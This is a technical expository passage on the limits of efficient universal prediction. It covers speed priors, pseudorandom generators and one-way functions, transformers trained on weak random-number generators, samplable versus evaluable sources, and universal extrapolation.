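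The figures are worse for S_Kt. If an error of one half is acceptable, the bound on the number of phases is 5 × 10^42, and the number of steps has more than 10^42 digits. The direct mixture of all programs with at most 100 bits and n² steps would lose at most 101 bits on the same sequence and take about 2^141 steps. S_Kt does not need these two limits, and its loss bound is only 39 bits higher, but its computation is far longer.

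### Open questions

Filan and colleagues leave four questions open: whether S_Fast predicts random sources, whether the loss bounds can be improved, how fast the two priors can be computed, and how long it would take to compute a mixture that discounts whole sources, instead of individual programs, by their computation time. The gap in the third question is large, since the known algorithms take exponential or doubly exponential time and the lower bound rules out only polynomial time.

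These questions appear to remain open. Leike's thesis, from the same year, still reports no comparable result for S_Fast on random sources, and a university page lists only six citations of the paper by Filan and colleagues. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) applies quantum algorithms to a truncated speed prior that runs programs of a fixed length for n² steps, but gives no guarantee that the truncated version approaches the full one. Goldberg and colleagues use a different method, which works if an efficient program can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity.

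Even with a fast algorithm, S_Kt would be a flawed benchmark because its penalty on running time is so light. Suppose a sequence depends on a secret 100-bit number. A program that contains the number can print the sequence quickly but is 100 bits longer. Another program might find the number by testing all 2^100 possibilities against a clue in its code. At 10^18 steps per second the search would take 40,000 years, but its penalty under S_Kt is about 100 bits, the same as for storing the number. Over a million symbols, either penalty comes to 0.0001 bits per symbol. A neural network might have a much higher loss than S_Kt on such a sequence and still have made the best possible use of its computing time.

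## Pseudorandom sequences

Putnam's construction defeats a given predictor with a sequence that takes slightly longer to produce than the predictor takes to run, so a slower predictor can still predict it. Ciphers produce sequences that are harder to predict. A cipher can turn a short secret key into a long string of bits very quickly, but as far as anyone knows, a predictor without the key can do little better than guess, even if it runs for far longer than the cipher.

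### One-way functions and generators

A *one-way function* f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Some polynomial-time program computes f(x), but any randomized polynomial-time program given f(x) for a random k-bit x has only a *negligible* chance of finding an input with that output. A quantity is negligible if it is smaller than any fixed power of 1/k once k is large enough.

Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function, because nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) also list candidates based on discrete logarithms and on lattices. They note that a quantum computer could break the candidates based on factoring and discrete logarithms. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem.

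A *pseudorandom generator* G is a polynomial-time program that stretches a random seed of s bits into n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. A test is a randomized polynomial-time program that accepts or rejects a string. Its *advantage* ε is the difference between its chance of accepting an output of G and its chance of accepting n coin tosses. The advantage must be negligible for every test. A test with unlimited time could distinguish the two by trying all 2^s seeds.

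One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. In one direction, a generator G that doubles the length s of its seed is itself a one-way function. Suppose an efficient program could find seeds for a noticeable share of G's outputs. A test could run this program on a string and accept if G produces the string from the seed it finds. The test would accept that share of G's outputs but at most a fraction 2^−s of all strings of length 2s, because G has at most 2^s outputs among 2^(2s) strings. The test would therefore efficiently distinguish G's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the assumption that G is pseudorandom.

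The other direction is much harder. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby published a proof in 1999. An older construction, which Liu and Pass use as a starting point, works if f is also a permutation, meaning that it only rearranges the strings of each length. It takes two random strings x and r, of k bits each, and outputs f(x), r and one extra bit, which is the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. The first 2k output bits are perfectly random. Oded Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that any program that guesses the extra bit noticeably better than chance can be used to recover x from f(x). The construction thus turns 2k random bits into 2k + 1 pseudorandom ones. Using f(x) and r as the next seed gives another extra bit, and this step can be repeated to produce any polynomial number of bits.

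### The next-bit test

The definition of a generator covers efficient tests of every kind, but in 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed that it is enough to consider tests that predict the next bit. A generator's output passes every efficient test if and only if, for every i, no efficient predictor that sees the first i − 1 bits can guess bit i noticeably better than chance.

One half of the proof is immediate. If a predictor guesses bit i correctly with probability ½ + δ, a test can run the predictor and accept if the guess is right. The test accepts coin tosses with probability ½, so its advantage is δ.

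The other half is known as the *hybrid argument*. Suppose a test accepts G's outputs with probability ε more than it accepts coin tosses. Let Hᵢ be a string that takes its first i bits from an output of G and its other n − i bits from coin tosses, and let pᵢ be the probability that the test accepts Hᵢ. H₀ consists entirely of coin tosses and Hₙ is an output of G, so

ε = pₙ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁).

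At least one of these n differences, say pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, must be ε/n or more. A predictor that has seen the first i − 1 bits of an output can use it as follows.

1. Toss a coin to choose a candidate c for bit i, and fill the remaining positions with further coin tosses.
2. Run the test on the resulting string.
3. Predict c if the test accepts, and the opposite of c if it rejects.

If c happens to be the true bit, the string is an Hᵢ and the test accepts with probability pᵢ. Let q be the probability that it accepts when c is wrong. Without knowing whether c is right, the string is an Hᵢ₋₁, so pᵢ₋₁ is the average of pᵢ and q, and q = 2pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ. The prediction is right if c is right and the test accepts, or if c is wrong and the test rejects. The probability of this is

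½pᵢ + ½(1 − q) = ½ + pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ ≥ ½ + ε/n.

For example, suppose a generator outputs its seed followed by the seed's parity. A test that accepts strings with an even number of 1s accepts every output but only half of all strings, so ε is ½. Every hybrid except the last also passes half the time, so the whole difference in acceptance probability arises at the last bit, and the predictor predicts that bit correctly with probability 1.

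Dividing by n can make the predictor very weak. A test with an advantage of 0.01 on a million bits might yield a predictor that is right with probability only 0.50000001. This is still enough for the proof, because a non-negligible quantity divided by a polynomial remains non-negligible.

### The gap in log loss

Each seed defines an evaluable source that gives probability 1 to the string G prints from that seed. A mixture that weights all 2^s seeds equally loses at most s bits on any of these strings, however large n is.

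Efficient predictors lose almost n bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove this with a family of tests. Let P be a predictor that computes P(x) in polynomial time, and say that it saves t bits on x if its loss is n − t. Saving at least t bits requires P(x) ≥ 2^(t−n). Since P's probabilities add up to at most 1, at most 2^(n−t) strings can have such a high probability, and n coin tosses produce one of them with probability at most 2^−t. Checking whether P saves at least t bits is itself an efficient test, so an output of G passes with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Over t from 1 to n, these probabilities add up to at most 1 + nε, and allowing for fractions of a bit adds at most 1 more. The average saving is thus at most 2 + nε bits, and the average loss is at least

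n − 2 − nε.

Since ε is negligible and n is a polynomial in s, nε goes to zero. The proof allows P to contain a polynomial amount of stored data, if G is secure against tests that contain such data. So it also covers a neural network whose weights come from training on the outputs of millions of other seeds.

A cipher with a 256-bit key can generate a pseudorandom string of a billion bits by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3, … and joining the results. Finzi and colleagues describe the random numbers in JAX, a numerical computing library, as encrypted counters of this kind. The mixture over all keys loses at most 256 bits, so it compresses the string from 125 MB to about 32 bytes. It loses nearly all of these bits at the start, because each new bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. But running the mixture would take more than 10^51 years at 10^18 steps per second, even if checking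 a key took only one step. A predictor with time to check only 2^100 keys would include the right one with probability 2^−156. If the cipher is as strong as its designers hope, even the best practical predictor loses almost exactly a billion bits.

This gap is conjectural for every real cipher. Even a proof that one-way functions exist would not prove it, because the theory concerns seeds whose length grows without limit, and a real cipher has a fixed key length.

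Because of this gap, no efficient predictor can usefully dominate all 2^s sources. If one dominated them all with the same constant c, its loss on every output would be at most log(1/c) bits, so log(1/c) would have to be at least n − 2 − nε. Always guessing ½ already dominates these sources with c = 2^−n, so the efficient predictor's constant could be at most about four times as large.

This obstacle is also stronger than the diagonal argument. For example, a single generator that runs in time n² would produce output that no predictor running in time n³, n^100 or any other polynomial could predict well. If such generators exist, no polynomial amount of extra time is enough for a predictor to predict all faster sources with a useful constant.

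### Why the seed has to grow

The theorem does not apply when a generator produces an endless sequence of bits from a single fixed 256-bit seed. The mixture over all 2^256 seeds runs in polynomial time, like the direct mixture with a fixed L, and its regret is at most 256 bits. A program that already contains the right seed is also fast, and it predicts every bit without loss.

Like Vovk's predictor, a polynomial-time predictor can cover seeds of every length by trying longer seeds as the sequence grows. If it tries seeds of up to log n bits after n symbols, it reaches the 256-bit seeds only after 2^256 symbols, so its regret bound against such a seed is about 2^256 bits instead of 256.

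If the seed length s is √n, a 1,000-bit seed generates a million bits, and a million-bit seed generates a trillion. The number of seeds, 2^√n, exceeds every polynomial in n for large n, while the mixture's regret is only √n bits, which approaches zero as a share of n. The seed can grow much more slowly, for example as n^0.01, but a seed of c·log n bits is too short because Vovk's predictor covers programs of that length.

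The result can also be stated in terms of the seed length s. If pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient predictor has regret bounded by a polynomial in s for all s. For any polynomial bound, such as s^10, some generator outputs more than s^10 + 3 bits, and any efficient predictor loses nearly one bit per output bit on average.

Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have also built or proposed functions that are secure only against weaker opponents, such as programs limited to quadratic time or circuits of limited depth. They suggest that these smaller gaps may matter for machine learning, because a transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each symbol.

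### Transformers on weak generators

Many programs use generators that are fast but not secure, and these make it possible to test what a neural network can learn. The simplest are *linear congruential generators*, which compute each number from the last as

x_{t+1} = (a·x_t + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Odd and even numbers alternate, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps. The last two digits together repeat every four steps, and so on.

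Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on values of a and c not used in training. For m = 2,048, one layer and one attention head were enough. The model's accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because attending to the number 2^k steps back lets it copy the last k binary digits. The team confirmed this by blocking all attention except the strongest connection, after which the model could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

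With two layers, the method worked for moduli m up to 2^32, though at that size only one of five training runs reached and kept 100 percent accuracy. The number of terms the model needed grew roughly as m^(1/4). When m also varied and the models were tested on values not used in training, they needed at least three layers, and the largest modulus in these tests was 2^16.

These generators are much easier to predict by algebra. In the test sequences with m a power of two, the difference between successive numbers is always odd, so it is possible to divide by it modulo m. The first three numbers of the example, 1, 8 and 11, have differences of 7 and 3. The only a for which 7a leaves a remainder of 3 modulo 16 is 5, and c is then 8 − 5 = 3. Three numbers therefore determine the rest of the sequence. For m = 2^32, a mixture over all 2^93 allowed combinations of a, c and starting number would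 have a total loss of 93 bits on the first three numbers and no loss afterwards.

*Permuted congruential generators* hide the state of a linear generator by shifting, combining and rotating its bits and outputting only part of the result. The Python library NumPy uses one with a 128-bit state by default. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models with up to about 50 million parameters on versions with states of 14 to 22 bits, and again tested them on new values of a and c. For a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, models trained on one type of generator were almost always right after seeing 128 outputs. A single model trained on several types was right more than 90 percent of the time after seeing 512. In a separate test, a model predicted the 256th bit with 95 percent accuracy even though the generator produced only the top bit of a 16-bit linear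 state.

| | Linear | Permuted |
|---|---|---|
| Largest modulus in the tests | 2^32 | 2^22 |
| Accuracy required | 100% | 90% |
| Terms needed to reach it | grows as about m^(1/4) | about ½√m |

For a 22-bit state, the transformer needs ½√m = 1,024 outputs. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that a search through every a, c and starting state would take 3.75·m^2.5 operations, or 1.4 × 10^17 in this case, and about five outputs contain enough information to identify the right combination. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second could finish this search in a fraction of a second, so the mixture over all combinations is a feasible benchmark at this size. The transformer needs about 200 times as much data as the mixture.

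Training also became harder as the modulus grew. At m = 2^20, a model trained from scratch predicted the 640th output with only 4 percent accuracy after 75,000 training steps. Accuracy rose to 97 percent when training started from a model trained on m = 2^18 and the data initially included 1 percent of sequences with that smaller modulus. At m = 2^22, the same approach gave 93 percent accuracy at the 1,279th output.

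These results provide little evidence about secure generators, or even about NumPy's. If the ½√m rule continued to hold, a model would need 9 × 10^18 outputs to predict a generator with a 128-bit state. NumPy's generator is still insecure, because a conventional attack that Tao and Barkeshli cite needs only 64 outputs and at most 20,000 hours of processor time, though the attacker must know the multiplier a. The attack exploits weaknesses that the transformers' methods don't.

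Computing a generator is also different from predicting it. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can simulate linear congruential generators and the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. A network could similarly compute a secure generator if it had the seed, but an observer trying to predict the generator sees only its output.

### Time-bounded entropy

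Shannon entropy does not measure how hard it is to predict a pseudorandom generator's output. If a generator expands a random 256-bit seed into a billion bits, and different seeds give different outputs, the entropy of the output is only 256 bits. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time, is also small for every output, because a short program can contain both the generator and the seed.

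Finzi and colleagues instead measure what an observer with limited time can predict. For a random string X and a time limit T, they consider all programs P that can both compute probabilities and draw samples within the limit, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[−log P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The second term, the expected log loss of the chosen program, is the *time-bounded entropy* of X. The length of the program is its *epiplexity*, which they intend as a measure of the structure that the observer can find.

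A sequence of n fair coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can give every string the same probability. The log-loss bound implies that the output of a secure generator with a random seed has nearly the same entropy and epiplexity for every polynomial time limit. If the seed is fixed and the program can be chosen with knowledge of it, the same string has almost no time-bounded entropy. The best program then contains the 256-bit seed, so the epiplexity is about 256 bits plus the length of the generator.

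Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, there are random strings whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, which is about 30 for a billion bits. They acknowledge that this lower bound is far below the growth they see on some natural data.

Nobody can search all programs for the best one, so the team trains neural networks instead. The simpler of their two estimates of epiplexity, which they describe as heuristic, adds up the gap between the training loss and its final value over the whole of training. The other encodes the training process explicitly by having a student network learn from samples that a teacher network generates. This second estimate typically takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives a value several times smaller.

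The estimates of time-bounded entropy are only upper bounds, since a better program might exist. One experiment uses *cellular automata*, rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. The networks were given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they soon predicted the result almost perfectly, and under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the estimated entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity close to zero. Finzi and colleagues conclude that rule 30's output is intractable to predict with limited computation.

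That conclusion is too strong. A program of a few lines can compute the final row exactly with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, far less work than training a network. If the time limit allows these updates, the true time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity are both close to zero. In another of the paper's experiments, a transformer learned to predict rule 30 perfectly over eight steps. The high estimate for 48 steps shows that those networks failed to learn the computation. The permuted generator with a modulus of 2^20 is similar, because its output would have looked almost random to anyone who trained models only from scratch.

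## Sources that are easy to sample but hard to evaluate

A pseudorandom generator with a random seed is a *samplable* source, meaning that a polynomial-time program with access to coin tosses can print strings with the same probabilities as the source. Trevisan, Vadhan and Zuckerman (2004), in *Compression of Samplable Sources*, consider samplable sources a reasonable model of natural and man-made processes, because generating data from any other source would be intractable. If they are right, a predictor that covers only evaluable sources may miss many of these processes.

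### Sampling, evaluating and continuing

Next-symbol probabilities are enough to draw a random string from a source, compute the probability of a given string, or draw a random continuation of a given prefix. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each conditioned on the symbols before it. To draw a string, one tosses a coin with the predicted bias, appends the result and repeats. To continue a prefix, one starts the same procedure at its end.

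For prediction, drawing continuations is nearly as good as knowing the probabilities. The predictor can draw N continuations of the past, count how many begin with a 1, and apply Laplace's rule to the counts. The expected extra loss is then at most 1.44/(N+1) bits per binary symbol, by a bound for this rule used in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026). With 1,000 continuations per symbol, the total over a million symbols is at most about 1,440 bits.

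The ability to draw whole strings from a source is much weaker than the ability to compute their probabilities or continue a given prefix. One can continue a prefix by drawing strings until one begins with it, but for a prefix of 100 fair coin tosses this takes 2^100 draws on average. If the source is a secure pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit seed, no efficient program can compute the probabilities or continue prefixes. A program that computed the probabilities could distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses, because the generator gives probability zero to nearly all the strings that coin tosses produce. A program that continued prefixes could predict the output, because after 300 bits almost certainly only one seed still fits, and that seed determines the remaining bits.

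Computing the probability of a whole string can also be easy when continuing a prefix is hard. Let f be a one-way function, and let a source print f(x) followed by x, for a random k-bit x. A string (y, x) has probability 2^−k if f(x) = y and zero otherwise, so computing its probability takes one evaluation of f, but continuing the prefix y requires inverting f.

| Source | Draw a string | Probability of a whole string | Continue a prefix |
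|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | easy | easy | easy |
| f(x), then x | easy | easy | hard |
| Generator with a random seed | easy | hard | hard |

The probability of a prefix is a sum over all strings that begin with it, and this sum may have exponentially many terms. A source is evaluable only if we can calculate this sum for every prefix, so the coin is the only evaluable source in the table.

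### A samplable source that no evaluable one dominates

An evaluable predictor might still dominate the other two sources without matching their probabilities exactly, though the log-loss bound already rules this out for generators. Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989) had reached the same conclusion directly in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, where they prove that if one-way functions exist, there is a samplable distribution that no evaluable one dominates, even up to a polynomial factor.

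The proof is simplest when f is one-to-one and its output is as long as its input. The source picks a length k with probability proportional to 1/k², tosses k coins to get x, and chooses at random how many bits of x to print. It then prints f(x) and that many bits from the start of x. Each possible output has probability about 1/(k³·2^k).

Suppose a polynomial-time program P computes probabilities that are smaller than these by a factor of at most k^c. Then we can use P to find x from y = f(x). The search starts with the empty prefix, extends it by a 0 and by a 1, and evaluates P on y paired with each extension. It discards an extension if its probability is below 1/(k^(c+3)·2^k), and keeps extending the others. It never discards a true prefix of x, because P dominates the source, so it reaches x, which it can recognise by computing f.

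The search is short because P's probabilities add up to at most 1. At most k^(c+3)·2^k pairs can reach the threshold, an average of k^(c+3) for each of the 2^k values of y. If k is 100 and c is 1, the average is 10^8 prefixes, whereas trying every x would take about 10^30 attempts. P would therefore let us invert f efficiently on most inputs, contradicting the assumption that f is one-way.

The source must cut x off at a random point. If it always printed all of x, P would only need to check whether f(x) = y. With the random cutoff, every prefix of x can be a complete output, so P must also give high probability to the right prefixes. For one-way functions that are not one-to-one, Ben-David and colleagues first add random hash values, which make the function one-to-one on a large enough share of its inputs.

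The difference between the two kinds of source matters when setting puzzles. An evaluable source has a standard sampler whose coin tosses anyone can reconstruct from its output, so a person who uses it to generate a hard problem has no secret that would help to solve it. With a samplable source, the person may know the answer, for example if they choose two primes and publish only their product.

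### The time-bounded universal distribution

Evaluating the direct mixture of all short programs is slow because it requires adding up every program's predictions. Sampling from a mixture is faster because it requires running only one program. The *time-bounded universal distribution* Q_t uses this shortcut. The following procedure draws an n-bit sample from Q_t.

1. Toss coins to choose a program. The first tosses give its length s in binary, with every digit written twice and 01 as an end mark, and the next s tosses give the program itself.
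2. Run the program for at most t steps, with further coin tosses whenever it asks for random bits.
3. Print the first n bits of its output, adding 0s if there are fewer than n. If the tosses in step 1 do not follow the format, print only 0s.

Let D be any source that an s-bit program samples within t steps. For s = 100, the length has seven binary digits, so the length, the end mark and the program take 14 + 2 + 100 = 116 tosses. The procedure therefore chooses this program with probability 2^−116, and its output then has exactly the distribution D. Other programs can only add to the probability of a string, so

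Q_t(x) ≥ 2^−116·D(x)

for every string x. In general, the exponent is at most s + 2 log s + 4. The inequality also holds for prefixes, because one can sum both sides over the strings that begin with a given prefix. Q_t thus has a regret of at most 116 bits against every source with a 100-bit sampler, including sources that no efficient program can evaluate.

If t is one million, a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second can run the chosen program in a trillionth of a second, however many programs the mixture contains. Q_t also nearly belongs to the class it covers, because a short program that contains t can sample from Q_t in time polynomial in t. Putnam's construction does not rule this out, because the program that defeats a predictor has to compute the predictor's probabilities, and sampling does not provide them.

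If one-way functions exist, no efficient program can compute these probabilities even roughly. Suppose a 2,000-bit program expands a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. Q_t then gives each output a probability of at least 2^−2,280, where the exponent counts 2,024 bits for the program and 256 for the seed. Of all million-bit strings, fewer than one in a thousand can have a probability above 2^−999,990. An estimate of −log Q_t(x) could therefore be wrong by 400,000 bits in either direction, and we could still use it to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses.

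Drawing a continuation of a prefix from Q_t is just as hard. Q_t has an expected loss of at most 2,280 bits on the generator's output, so a next bit drawn from Q_t would be wrong at most about 1,580 times in a million on average. A program that drew these bits would therefore predict the generator almost perfectly. The next section covers the case in which one-way functions do not exist and drawing continuations from Q_t becomes feasible.

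Q_t is therefore hard to use as a benchmark for neural networks. A known fast program that prints a file gives an upper bound on Q_t's loss on that file, but there is no feasible general way to compute how far below that bound the loss is.

### Limits on compression

A compressor can do better than a predictor because it doesn't have to predict symbols in order. Suppose a source prints the output of a pseudorandom generator followed by its seed. A compressor that sees the whole string can store only the seed, and the decompressor can run the generator again. A predictor sees the seed only after it has lost nearly one bit per symbol on the generator's output. Arnon and colleagues report that Mazor, Morgan and Pass used such a source to separate general compression from the kind that corresponds to next-symbol prediction.

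If the source prints only the generator's output, seeing the whole string no longer helps. Trevisan and colleagues credit Leonid Levin with observing that, if one-way functions exist, then for any fixed ε > 0 some samplable sources have an entropy of only n^ε, yet no polynomial-time compressor can reduce them to n − 3 bits on average, even if it contains the sampler's code. If a compressor shortened the generator's outputs on average and decompression recovered them, the same would have to hold for coin tosses. Otherwise, compressing a string, decompressing it and checking the result would distinguish the two. But there are too few short files to represent nearly all n-bit strings.

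Samplers with little memory are much easier to evaluate. Trevisan and colleagues consider samplers that use memory proportional to log n and can't return to earlier coin tosses. Their algorithm compresses the output of any such sampler to within 2 bits of its entropy in polynomial time. A sampler with 20 bits of memory, for example, has about a million memory states. A program can keep track of the probability of each state and use those probabilities to calculate the probability of any string. This method fails on a generator with a 256-bit seed because the generator has to remember the seed, and 2^256 states are too many to track.

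The structure of the data sometimes makes it possible to evaluate probabilities by sampling, even when the sampler has a larger memory. For example, a perfect matching pairs every point on one side of a graph with a point on the other side along the graph's edges. Once one pair is fixed, the rest form a perfect matching of a smaller graph, so a sampler that works for every graph can also sample continuations of a partial matching. For sources with this property, Trevisan and colleagues compress the data to an expected length within 5 bits of the entropy.

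### Limits on autoregressive models

Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they compute a probability for each next symbol from the text so far. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that this restricts what the models can represent, however long they train. The result holds even if a model uses different parameters for each string length, as long as the number of parameters and the running time grow only polynomially with the length. If circuits of polynomial size cannot solve all problems in NP, as is commonly assumed, then some sets of strings are easy to recognise, but no such model can give positive probability to exactly the strings in the set.

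For example, suppose each valid string is a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make it true. Checking a complete string is easy. But an autoregressive model must assign the formula a probability before any values appear, and that probability must be zero if no values can satisfy the formula. The model would therefore have to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem.

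The difficulty remains for some sources that are easy to sample. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of sentences that state a number and then its two prime factors. An ordinary program can pick the primes first and multiply them, but an autoregressive model has to output the product before the factors. If factoring is hard, the output distribution of any efficient autoregressive model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the correct one, where 1 would mean no overlap.

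Arnon and colleagues prove that such limits remain even when a model can sample the next symbol without computing its probability. They also measure how much hidden memory could help. A model without hidden memory can approximate one that carries k hidden bits from one symbol to the next if it is roughly 2^k times larger. This factor is about a million for 20 bits and about 10^77 for a 256-bit seed. Another remedy is to let the model insert symbols anywhere in the text, so that it can write the factors first and then put their product in front of them.

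Lin and colleagues compare two other kinds of model that avoid the limits of autoregressive models. *Energy-based* models give every string a score proportional to its probability, without computing the constant that would make the scores add up to 1. *Latent-variable* models first generate hidden symbols and then remove them from the output.

| Model | Score a given string | Draw a string |
|---|---|---|
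| Autoregressive | easy | easy |
| Energy-based | easy | hard in general |
| Latent-variable | hard in general | easy |

A language model that writes private notes before it answers is a latent-variable model if readers see only the answer. It can choose two primes in its notes and then print their product followed by the factors. But computing the probability of an answer requires summing over all the notes that could have led to it.

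### Learning labels from simulated data

Some kinds of learning need only samples from Q_t, not its probabilities. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses such samples to predict labels. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a data point, guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the correct label. The points come from an unknown source and may depend on each other in any way. A fixed function from a known class determines the labels without noise. That function makes no mistakes, so the learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes.

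The difficulty of the class depends on its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible combination. For example, a *threshold* assigns 1 to every number above some cutoff and 0 to all others. Thresholds have d = 1 because none of them can assign 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

The algorithm works with any time limit chosen in advance for sampling the source.

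1. Draw about T simulated sequences from Q_t and take one randomly chosen point from each.
2. List all the ways in which functions in the class can label these points. There are at most about T^d of them, not 2^T. For thresholds there are only T + 1.
3. For each labelling, ask an *error-minimising oracle* for functions in the class that fit it, and combine three of them into a candidate by majority vote.
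4. Predict the real labels with a randomly chosen candidate, giving less weight to candidates that have made mistakes.

Choosing among the candidates costs about d log T mistakes. The best candidate is expected to disagree with the true function on only about d of the T points in a simulated sequence. On the real source, dominance can increase this number by at most a factor of about 2^(K + 2 log K), where K is the length of the shortest program that samples the source within the time limit. Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is therefore at most

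d log T + d·2^(K + 2 log K).

For a fixed source, the second term does not grow with T, so the share of wrong guesses goes to zero. But for thresholds, the bound is about 100,000 mistakes with a 10-bit program and 10^34 with a 100-bit program. Voitovych and colleagues reduce the second term to about dK, or 100 mistakes for the 100-bit program, using running time exponential in T. The efficient algorithm runs in time polynomial in T^d and in the time limit for the source. This is polynomial in T only for a fixed d, and for d = 5 and a million rounds, T^d is 10^30. Each call to the oracle also counts as a single step, although finding a function that fits the data can itself be hard.

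Labels can be easy to predict even when the data points are not. Suppose each point is a block of cipher output with a fresh random key, read as a number between 0 and 1, and labeled by whether it exceeds a fixed cutoff. Predicting the next block is infeasible, but the learner sees the block before guessing its label. It can err only if the block lies between the closest earlier points on either side of the cutoff. For uniformly random points, this gap has an expected length of at most 2/t in round t, so the learner makes fewer than 30 mistakes on average in a million rounds. The key does not add to K, because the sampler obtains it from coin tosses.

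The labelling function must be fixed before those tosses. Otherwise a source could choose a secret cutoff at random and always print the midpoint of the interval known to contain it. Each label would then reveal one new binary digit of the cutoff, and if a pseudorandom generator had produced these digits, no efficient learner could do much better than guess. To follow this strategy with a cutoff fixed in advance, the sampler must contain the generator's seed, so K is at least about the length of the seed. The example shows that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can achieve a regret bound with a polynomial in K in place of the exponential term.

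The restrictions to noiseless labels and a small d arise because the learner draws whole samples. Voitovych and colleagues prove that, if the labelling function lies outside the class, no finite number of samples can rule out regret proportional to T, even for thresholds. They also construct classes for which any learner that relies on samples and the oracle needs a number of samples exponential in d. Both obstacles disappear if the learner can draw continuations of the data so far. The regret is then at most about √(dT(1+D)), where D is the KL divergence from the true source to the simulator. The algorithm also runs in polynomial time, even if d is large. If one-way functions exist, Q_t cannot provide these continuations. Voitovych and colleagues build simulators that can provide them for narrower classes, such as systems in which each state is an unknown linear function of the previous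 one plus random noise.

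## Universal prediction if one-way functions do not exist

Many of the limits on efficient predictors depend on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. *Extrapolation* means taking an efficient sampler and the beginning of one of its outputs, then drawing a random continuation with nearly the correct probabilities. *Universal extrapolation* is feasible if efficient programs can do this for every efficient sampler. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved that universal extrapolation is feasible if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

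If universal prediction is possible, then one-way functions do not exist. To see this, consider a source that prints f(x) and then x. Continuing the prefix f(x) means inverting f, so a universal predictor can be used to invert f. Conversely, if one-way functions do not exist, an inverter can be used to build a universal predictor.

### From inverting a sampler to continuing its output

A sampler S turns a string r of coin tosses into an output S(r). Let f(r) be the first i bits of that output. This function is easy to compute, so if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient program can invert it on most outputs. To continue an i-bit prefix x, a predictor takes three steps.

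1. Use the inverter to find coin tosses r′ with f(r′) = x.
2. Run S on r′.
3. Print whatever S prints after the first i bits.

The result is a possible continuation, but it may not be a typical one. Suppose that after printing x, S tosses two more coins and prints a 0 if both land on heads and a 1 otherwise. An inverter that always returned two heads for these tosses would be correct every time, but the predictor would then always print a 0, although a 0 should have probability 1/4. The predictor therefore needs an r′ that is nearly uniformly random among all the coin tosses that lead to x. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that if efficient programs can invert every easily computed function, they can also find such nearly uniform inputs.

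*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) defines universal extrapolation as this kind of reverse sampling. It also uses Impagliazzo's 1992 companion result that efficient programs can approximate the probability of a given output if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If they do not exist, a pseudorandom generator with a random seed would no longer be hard to evaluate or continue, at least for most of its outputs.

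Counting sampled continuations gives estimates of the next bit's probability, which can be used for compression. Arithmetic coding requires the encoder and the decoder to use identical probabilities, but two sets of random draws give slightly different estimates. Goldberg and colleagues describe how to fix this by adding a small random shift to each estimate and rounding the result to a coarse grid. Both sides then almost always get the same values, and recording the shift adds only O(log n) bits to the file. For a source with an efficient next-bit predictor, the expected file length is within O(log n) bits of the entropy.

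### Computing the length of the shortest fast program

Universal extrapolation involves every sampler at once, but Liu and Pass found a single natural problem that is hard under the same condition. The problem is to compute K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the n-bit string x within t(n) steps, where t is a polynomial with t(n) ≥ (1+ε)n for some ε > 0. They proved that one-way functions exist exactly if K^t is *mildly hard on average*, which means that there is a polynomial p such that every efficient program gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings, for all large enough n.

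The hardness has to be mild because a trivial guess is nearly always close. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string, so guessing that the shortest program is as long as the string is rarely off by much more than 10 bits. Liu and Pass nevertheless show that an efficient program only slightly more reliable than this kind of guess could be used to break one-way functions.

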